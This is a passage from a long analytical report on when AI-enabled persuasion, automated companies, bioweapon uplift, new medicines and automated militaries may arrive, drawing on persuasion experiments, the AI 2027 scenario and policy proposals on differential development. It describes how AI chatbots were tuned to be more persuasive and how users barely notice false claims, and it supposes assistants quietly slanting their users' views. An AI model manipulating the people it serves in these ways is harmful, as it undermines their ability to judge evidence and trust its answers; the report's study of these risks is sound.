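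The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is better established, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

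It is less clear whether the AI won under equal conditions. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's win without these limits still counts, because writing quickly is part of being good at typed conversation.

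The rules also slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing before their partner had replied, though campaign staff can do both. Speaking at 150 words a minute, a debater could say almost 240 words in 95 seconds, more than four times as many as the debaters typed. The AI's lead might therefore be much smaller in a spoken debate, which the researchers didn't test.

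With that qualification, Altman's prediction has held up so far. By May 2026, AI had beaten expert persuaders in text but still fell short of human researchers and office staff at much of their work. Whether it did so "well before" becoming superhuman in general depends on when it reaches that level.

### Can it persuade almost anyone of almost anything?

The same experiments show that AI is far from irresistible. Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. More than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the policy, even though these were ordinary policy questions and the AI had their full attention. In the quiz, most people rejected the wrong answer even when Claude argued for it.

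AI can also get people to act, but mainly people who already agree with the cause. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied eight real petitions with 14,779 British adults. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed with their name and email address by 19.7 percentage points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition, even though the AI changed opinions mostly among those who didn't. Getting supporters to act can be very useful to a campaign, but it is much easier than getting people to act against their convictions.

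People sometimes cite a study on Reddit as stronger evidence. University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a forum where users invite others to change their minds. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), whose authors are from Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people do.

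The study can't support a claim that strong. People who post in that forum have said they are open to other views, and they decide for themselves whether to report a change of mind. The researchers also didn't randomly assign some users to human persuaders, so the comparison with humans is weak. They withdrew the study after an outcry over experimenting on people without their consent.

### What makes AI persuasive?

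Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They tried different instructions, such as telling the model to use stories or appeal to a person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

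The contest with the experts supports this explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Slowing it also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

But the number of claims can't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, to between four and five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims, so they must have been doing something else well. The experiment also changed the AI's speed and message length together, so it can't separate their effects.

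Message length may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the later AI wrote in one reply. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time. The instructions for Chen's chatbot also drew on deep canvassing, a method that relies on listening and sharing experiences. When Hackenburg and colleagues tried deep canvassing in 2025, it did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The Chen and Salvi studies may therefore have underestimated what the models could do.

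Training can make a model more persuasive. For the 2025 experiments, the researchers built a second AI model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to the effect of leading commercial models, but a group that can't afford one of those could use it to build a highly persuasive chatbot.

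Personalisation has mattered less than many people feared. The 2025 experiments tested several methods, from telling a model about a person's views to training it on personal data, and found an average gain of 0.4 points and never more than 1. The earlier debates with GPT-4 seemed to show a much larger benefit, but a calculation error had affected that conclusion. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. An assistant that someone has used for years would also have much more information about them than a short questionnaire provides.

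AI is also patient, but that probably isn't why it was more persuasive than the experts. The slowed AI lost its lead even though its conversations had as many turns as the fast one's, and the researchers saw no sign that the humans tired. Patience matters more for cost. The canvassers in the experiments earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation costs about £23. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation for their chatbot, which could also talk to thousands of people at once.

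### The cost in accuracy

When an AI gives more information, it often gives more false information too. Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training for persuasion also made the open models slightly less accurate.

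The falsehoods don't seem to be why AI is persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods probably appear because a model producing as many relevant facts as possible runs out of good ones and starts using doubtful ones.

People are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the experts, participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A developer who wants a persuasive AI to be honest therefore can't rely on users to complain about errors, and has to check its claims directly.

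### How long do the effects last?

Most of the effect fades within months. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of their chatbot's effect on immigration views remained after five weeks, about the same share as for the video. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a longer follow-up in September 2026, contacting the participants from their contest again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people responded 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead was only 1.5 points, but still statistically clear. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers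 had a detectable effect on what they gave.

A single conversation is therefore most useful shortly before a decision, such as a purchase or a vote. Regular conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has shown this. In the quiz, Claude became less persuasive as it went on, while human persuaders didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that people stopped trusting Claude once they found it unreliable. If so, repetition may work better for an AI that is usually right.

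### Why did persuasion come so early?

Persuasion has few of the physical bottlenecks that slow drug development and military automation. Better general-purpose models also tend to be more persuasive, even though their developers build them mostly for other work.

Results also come within minutes, so developers can collect training data quickly. The second model in the 2025 experiments learned from 56,283 conversations. These lasted about nine minutes each, so one person would need more than 8,000 hours to hold them all, while an AI holding 1,000 at once could finish in under nine hours. The main constraint is finding enough people to talk to. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't release most of the transcripts from the contest with the experts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

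These data cover only the immediate effect, so a model trained on them may be excellent at changing what people say at the end of a chat but much worse at changing what they believe a year later.

### What limits it outside experiments?

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention. A real campaign has to find people who are willing to talk to a chatbot about politics, and few are. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73, or less than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages.

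They nevertheless estimated that a chatbot could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. That result depends on assuming that the chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in the experiment, but that video would be only 1% as effective. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. With the median guess of 14%, video would cost only about $7 per voter, and the chatbot would be roughly 7 to 10 times as expensive. A model would have to be several times as persuasive to close this gap.

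The experts had good reason to expect small effects in real campaigns. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns in American general elections had minimal persuasive effects. Voters hear from both sides and many have already decided, whereas participants in the AI experiments heard only one side. If rival campaigns use equally good AI to reach the same people, much of the effect may cancel out.

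Distrust of AI could be another limit. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines how people in the United States and Britain react when asked to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them to change their opinion. But people may react differently to a real conversation. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself to participants as an AI or as a human. Distrust may therefore do more to stop people from starting a conversation with an AI than to make them harder to persuade during one.

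There may also be a limit to how far opinions can move. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with only 1.6 more points of persuasion. If that trend continued, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 through computing power alone would take about two million times as much of it. Better training could achieve more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions they had tested would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Readers can also absorb only so many facts in 15 minutes.

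Because of these limits, success in experiments doesn't show that AI can influence people at scale. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, so superhuman persuasion may be moving from demonstration to first use. But these reports don't show that AI works better than the campaigns' own staff. Wide use would mean AI changing many people's behaviour, and there is no good evidence of that yet.

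### Would a personal assistant protect people?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks people's own AI assistants will be a good defence against AI persuasion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun expects that a persuasive AI will first have to get past its target's assistant, which will be at least as intelligent and will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for an attacker to keep a decisive lead.

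Such a filter could help a lot with false claims, which people in the experiments barely noticed, because an assistant could check each claim before its user read it. But a one-sided argument can mislead even if every detail is accurate. An assistant that blocked such arguments would have to decide which opinions its user should hear, and many users wouldn't want that. Spam is easier to filter because almost nobody wants to read it.

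A more serious problem is that the assistant itself may be the persuader. It wouldn't have to compete for attention, because its user starts the conversation. The user may also trust it after years of correct answers about recipes and tax forms. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If an assistant with 100 million users changed the minds of 1% of them on some question, it would persuade a million people. By comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their chatbot advertisement to half of American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

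This could happen without anyone intending it. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. A model could pick up a slant from its training data and pass it on to its users. A developer could also add a slant deliberately by choosing which positions the model will argue for.

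LeCun's defence would work better if people used assistants from several independent developers, because one assistant could point out what another had left out. It would work badly if most people relied on a single assistant, because the same model would then be both persuading them and filtering the persuasion.

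## What order have forecasters given?

Few forecasters have tried to put technologies like these in order, although Forethought argued in December 2025 that knowing the order would be at least as useful for planning as knowing when advanced AI will arrive. It suspects that many people who plan for advanced AI assume only the fastest and most decisive changes matter, while others dismiss rapid change altogether.

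Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch quotes Ajeya Cotra's claim that superhuman AI agents would probably invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. The claim assumes that AI will improve very quickly once it does AI research, and that enough highly capable AI workers could build almost anything in a couple of years. Epoch finds the first assumption quite plausible, but says almost nobody has examined the second.

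Some existing forecasts are scenarios, which put all the developments on one timeline without giving its probability. Others are surveys and individual estimates, which give probabilities or median dates, but usually for one development at a time. A complete order is also much less certain than any of its parts. Someone who ranks five technologies and is 80% sure that each one comes before the next should give the whole order only about a 41% chance, if those four judgments are independent.

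### The order in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed order in *AI 2027*, a story that describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research with a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5. The story is based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After October 2027 it splits into two endings, and the later dates in this table come from the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

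| Date in the story | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Give substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons, though OpenBrain trains it to refuse |
| February 2027 | Hack almost as well as the best humans, in thousands of copies at once |
| March 2027 | Write code better than the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | Do most of OpenBrain's research, with some human guidance |
| July 2027 | Give amateurs effective bioweapon instructions, once an evaluator has retrained it to do so |
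| September 2027 | Hack at a superhuman level, and do AI research better than any human |
| November 2027 | Outdo any group of humans at office politics |
| 2028 | Produce new medicines every week, direct factories that make a million robots a month, and enter military service on a large scale |
| 2029 | Cure most diseases, and supply armies with swarms of tiny drones |

In the story, AI becomes superhuman at coding first, then at hacking and politics, and robots follow in 2028. The story gives no separate date for superhuman skill with bioweapons, but AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027.

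AI 2027 puts help with bioweapons first among the five technologies. Something close to an automated company follows in June 2027, when the AIs doing research at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, have their own divisions and managers. The company isn't fully automated, because its research would slow by half without its human researchers. Persuasion comes next, and new drugs and automated militaries arrive last, at about the same time. The drugs move through the FDA faster than any before them, but still "excruciatingly" slowly.

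Coding comes early in the story partly because OpenBrain concentrates on skills that speed up AI research. The training that teaches a model to write code also makes it a good hacker. Skill at choosing what to research comes later, as it has with real models. A company that concentrated on medicine or sales might produce a different order.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that AI has improved especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. By late 2026, AI agents had harmed outside organisations, but there was no public evidence that one had started a bioweapons project on its own. However, fear of bioweapons also came early, since OpenAI rated a model "High" in biology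 as a precaution in July 2025.

Alexander also thinks superhuman persuasion could come before the physical technologies, and that AI could use it to win support for building them. He doubts that the best human persuaders are anywhere near the limit of what is possible. Charisma seems to follow a bell curve, so the most charismatic person alive is just the most extreme of several billion people, and it would be a strange coincidence if that person were also at the limit. This is a good argument that more persuasive minds are possible, but it can't be used to predict when they will arrive. The authors only weakly predict superhuman persuasion, and their story doesn't depend on it.

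Robot production is the least certain part of the timetable. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, factories would need about ten doublings to reach a million a month. In the story, OpenBrain's AI achieves this in about a year, largely by converting existing factories. Alexander compares this to Willow Run, a plant that Ford built for the American government during the Second World War, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. He admits he is sceptical that superintelligent AI could do something similar in one year. If the robots took three years, the automated militaries in the story would arrive well after the first new medicines.

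In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He explains that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth working through even if each is unlikely. The authors consider their account much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI begins to speed up its own development. They thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they wrote that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median dates were somewhat later.

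### How well has the scenario held up?

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each measure had moved with how far it was predicted to move in the story. Averaged across categories, the measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate.

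The individual results varied a great deal. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up AI research less than predicted. One of the story's authors explains in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the shortfall was mostly because they had later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote it.

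They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the one about bioweapons. For that one, they cited OpenAI and Anthropic both raising their risk ratings for biology. The companies did this as a precaution, so it is weak evidence that the models could give terrorists substantial help. They thought AI was very good at helping people hack but were unsure how well it could hack alone.

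If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A uniform slowdown like this would change the dates but not the order. The order would change only if some abilities fell further behind than others, and the overall 65% figure doesn't measure that.

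Two of the five technologies have moved faster than in AI 2027. AI beat elite debaters in typed conversation by May 2026, about a year and a half before the scenario's Agent-5 masters office politics, although winning a 14-minute chat is much easier than steering a company for months. In the scenario, the Pentagon is still slowly working AI into its data analysis in late 2026, but by then American forces had already used a chatbot to help choose about 1,000 targets in one day of the war with Iran. AI 2027 may therefore have been more accurate about how AI companies would speed up their own research than about who else would use the results.

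Kokotajlo's dates have also moved back and forth. When the team published its grades, his median for full automation of coding was 2029. By November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

### Are forecasters good at this?

Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared by April 2025. Forecasters can make the same mistakes, predicting a capability too late and its wide use too early, with any technology that is easier to demonstrate than to use widely.

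Other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated commercial use. In a survey cited in the AI Futures Project's grades, respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. They overestimated the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025, predicting 88% when it was 81%.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it argues that someone could expect the same scores and still give later dates, because they think the scores are weaker evidence of real ability. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. Even if one of them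 predicted benchmark scores more accurately, that would therefore not settle which of them is right about automated companies.

Bold public claims have often been wrong. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review posted on an online forum, rates that statement as mostly false. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, in 2025. The review also marks this prediction as false, but a single miss is little evidence about his judgement. To judge that, we would need to check whether about six in ten of his 60% forecasts come true.

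Sceptics have made predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly frightening would have happened beyond the alarm that comes with hype, and that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR has estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That counts against the second prediction, but how much depends on what "meaningfully" means. Vague predictions are harder to grade, which is a reason to prefer the month-by-month detail of *AI 2027* even where its dates turn out wrong.

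### Forethought's three paths

Forethought describes three ways events might unfold instead of giving a single timeline. Two of these, the "silent intelligence explosion" and the "turbocharged economy", appeared earlier in the discussion of automated companies. It calls the third "epistemics first", after the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge. Forethought does not assign the five technologies to these paths, but its descriptions suggest where they would fall.

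On the silent path, none of the five technologies is widely used before superintelligent AI exists. Several could then arrive close together, probably starting with persuasion and automated companies, since neither needs factories or clinical trials. Forethought thinks that people who knew they were on this path should focus on making the AI safe and leave most other preparation until superintelligent AI can help.

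In the turbocharged economy, automated companies, or firms close to them, come first. Research speeds up in every field, though it still needs humans, so doctors could be prescribing some new AI-assisted drugs before an intelligence explosion begins. Bioweapons and military technology would also advance during this period. Forethought warns that powerful new technologies might trigger wars, and that different people may be in power by the time AGI arrives. It suggests preparing legal and technical rules for AI agents that are about as capable as people.

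On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought imagines it more as background infrastructure that determines what people see and which claims they trust than as an assistant they consult for particular jobs. Independent AI agents come later and connect to this system. Of the five technologies, persuasion is closest to this path, because a system that helps millions of people judge evidence could also mislead them. Superhuman prediction, the only item on Forethought's original list without its own section in this report, would also arrive early.

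Forethought leans towards the third path, but calls its answers tentative and is more confident that the question matters. Its case against the silent path applies to part of *AI 2027*. Alexander describes superintelligent AI in a data centre while the world outside is "otherwise unchanged", which is close to the silent path. But Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that by October 2027 in the same story, AI is doing 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, so the economy changes a good deal before superintelligence arrives. Forethought worries that the silent path gets too much attention because a world much like today's is easier to picture than one AI has already transformed.

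### Forecasts about one technology at a time

Many forecasts that could help with the order answer quite different questions, as several from earlier sections show.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial | When regulators could approve rentosertib, if conditions are favourable | Autumn 2029 to autumn 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | How long powerful AI would take to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years |
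| Biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | The chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
| Ajeya Cotra | When AI could maintain itself and keep growing without people | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Timothy B. Lee | The same | 50 years (median) |
| Sam Altman | When AI becomes superhuman at persuasion | "Well before" it is superhuman at general intelligence |

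Only Cotra and Lee answer the same question. Xu gives a date for one drug, while Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that is. The experts' 0.3% is the chance of a disaster in a single year, and it could stay low even if AI helped a great deal, because few people want to cause an epidemic. Altman gives an order but no date. A single ranking of these answers would therefore mix a regulator's decision with a threat assessment and a claim about ability.

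Forecasters can give very different answers to questions that look almost the same. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Assuming science continued without disruption, they gave an even chance that by 2047 machines working without help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave an even chance only by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation. The second date is 69 years after the first, though it should not be much later, since an occupation consists of tasks.

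The survey asked what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Even so, its two answers give very different impressions of how soon a company could do without staff. A forecaster who compared the task date with someone else's date for automated armies could get almost any order by choosing the wording.

### Starting from the technology

Epoch AI proposes a way to make such forecasts comparable. It has three steps:

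1. Define a specific technology concretely. Epoch's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

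The second step separates this from older work. Engineers and futurists have long worked out detailed designs for technologies that nobody could yet build, a practice known as exploratory engineering. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, used a 1980s probe design to argue that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the reachable universe. They didn't ask how much sooner the launch could happen with millions of AI engineers.

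Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. Electricity would then be unlikely to hold back an automated military for long. But Binder assumes that robots are already abundant, and building them may take longer than building the solar panels.

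The method could also show how much an order depends on its assumptions. Take a drug that AI begins to develop at parity, and an army that needs a million robots from factories making 10,000 in their first year. On the earlier timelines, the drug takes eight years with ordinary trials and three and a quarter with much shorter ones. The robots take about seven years if production doubles annually, but a little over two if it doubles every three months. The drug therefore comes first by almost four years if trials are short and factories grow slowly, while the army comes first by almost six if trials are ordinary and factories grow quickly. A forecaster who wants to improve the order should study trial rules and factory growth before refining the date of parity, because changing that date moves both technologies together.

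According to Epoch, most studies of advanced AI's effects on the world estimate economic growth, which reveals little about any particular technology. Even if we knew that AI would make the world economy a hundred times larger, we wouldn't know whether it could build molecular nanotechnology. Other studies compare machines with living things, such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Flies show that physical things can multiply quickly, but factories may have little in common with them.

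Critics also say that the future is too uncertain for this kind of exercise. Epoch answers with two successful predictions. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide communications system using three satellites about 19 years before engineers made the idea work. Epoch admits that it chose these cases to support its point, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts.

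Tsiolkovsky and Clarke each showed that something was possible without having to say when it would exist. Epoch counts this in the method's favour, because finding a plausible route is easier than predicting a date. But forecasters can't put technologies in order without estimating dates, or at least how long one technology will take compared with another. Both men also worked on problems that can largely be solved with physics. Similar calculations should work reasonably well for drone factories and power supplies, but less well for drugs, because nobody can yet calculate how a new molecule will affect a patient. They would work worst for persuasion and war, where people respond to what the AI does.

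The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch replies that forecasters can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI workers that each match top human experts at almost every cognitive task. If those workers could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

Even if a billion expert-level workers could not develop the technology in time, a superintelligence might still find a route they had missed. Epoch would still find a negative result useful, because it would show which abilities the disagreement is about. Suppose an analysis found that expert-level AI could run a company within months but needed ten years to replace clinical trials. Anyone who expected new medicines sooner would then have to explain what faster test a more intelligent AI would invent.

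## Would one arrival change the others, and can the order be chosen?

The first of these technologies to arrive could speed up or delay the others, though surveys usually estimate each arrival date separately. A profitable automated company could pay for medical research, and an epidemic caused by a bioweapon could lead governments to halt AI development before anyone has automated an army. If these effects are strong, anyone who influences which technology arrives first will also influence when the others arrive.

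### How could one technology affect another?

In the table, a documented link has already occurred in some form, while a conjectured one has not. The delays are rough estimates.

| Link | Likely effect | Evidence | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological research to medicines and weapons | Speeds up both | Documented | 3 to 8 years for medicines, possibly less for weapons |
| Automated companies to new drugs | Speeds them up | Conjectured, though AI companies already fund biology | About 2 years to build a laboratory, then the drug's own timetable |
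| Companies to militaries | Speeds them up | Documented for companies that people run | Months for software, years for machines |
| Persuasion to regulation | Loosens or tightens it | Conjectured | Weeks for a vote, years for most laws |
| A biological or military shock to AI development | Slows it or redirects it | Conjectured, with partial precedents | Days for a company, years for a treaty |

Medicines and biological weapons depend on the same knowledge of how diseases spread and how the body responds. Some of the virus experiments that laboratories do to prepare for pandemics would also interest people trying to make a weapon.

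Profits from automated companies would probably reach drug development too late to affect the first new medicines. Suppose an automated company earns enough by the start of 2030 to build a laboratory, and construction takes two years. A drug begun there in 2032 would reach patients in 2040 with ordinary trials, or in 2035 with much shorter ones. Either date is three years later than it would be for the hypothetical drug begun in 2029. The money would help sooner if it paid for trials of existing candidates, such as the osteoporosis drugs that companies avoid because of the cost.

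Commercial inventions have often become military ones. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that merchants wanted for navigation and that also changed naval warfare. The malaria drug quinine also helped European armies operate in places where disease had kept them out. Armies now use general-purpose chatbots within months of their release. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, suggests that a leading AI company could quickly build its own automated military during an industrial explosion, though nothing like that has happened.

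Persuasion could change the rules that hold the other technologies back. A drug company might use it to argue for shorter trials, and campaigners might use it to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. But most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months, and most laws take longer than that to pass, so a campaign would have to keep talking to voters or reach a few lawmakers just before they vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an opposite danger, that people who know AI can argue for anything will become harder to persuade. Health officials might then struggle to win support for a good vaccine.

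The effect of a shock would depend on what kind it was. An epidemic that investigators traced to AI would probably lead to restrictions on AI models and more money for vaccines. A country that lost a battle to automated forces would more likely spend heavily on its own. Generous and colleagues note that even rival powers cooperated to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which suggests that a frightening technology can bring opponents together. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

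### Speeding up protection first

The idea of choosing the order is older than modern AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that bans alone could not control dangerous technologies. If an invention promises large profits and doesn't require rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is illegal. A ban that some people break is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned product is a weapon that copies itself.

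Governments can, however, influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying weapons agents. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it. That exception is hard to apply because each country may consider itself responsible.

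Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political condition in his essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin wants people to build technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority, because that authority may itself be dangerous. He calls this position defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

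*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filtered indoor air has slowed the virus, and pocket air testers can recognise it a day after scientists identify its genetic sequence. About 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a test warns them, and the outbreak ends within two months without a lockdown.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technologies. His first answer is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop harmful AI. He would also consider holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security.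 He concedes that liability would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and all the chips would stop if one body refused.

In August 2025, *Preparing for Launch*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, applied Buterin's logic to American policy. The institute wants the government to fund defensive and beneficial technologies that markets neglect. It predicts that AI will improve fastest in fields where computers can read the data, people can check answers quickly, and users can adopt a new ability without delay. Governments can improve these conditions for a particular technology, for instance by releasing their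 agencies' scientific data.

The institute also objects that differential development, as first conceived, considered the risks of new technologies but not their benefits. It cites Jacob Trefethen, a funder of global health research, who listed achievable medical technologies that together could save about 3.6 million lives a year. That is 300 times the Centre for the Governance of AI's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year from lone attackers with AI. The comparison leaves out attacks by states and much worse pandemics, but it is still a strong argument against slowing all of biology to prevent weapons.

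Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up the development of AI tools that help people reason and cooperate, such as forecasters, fact-checkers, negotiators and treaty inspectors, so that governments have them before they face the hardest decisions. An AI inspector could examine two countries' secrets and reveal only whether each had kept its promises. Developers could get such tools sooner by collecting training data, designing tests, reserving computing power and persuading institutions to try them.

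Forethought expects some applications to arrive only weeks or months sooner, and neglected ones perhaps years sooner. Even a few months could decide whether a protective ability arrives before the danger it is meant to address. But the same applications could also help a small group seize power or make threats that its victims cannot ignore.

### Could biological defences be ready by 2029?

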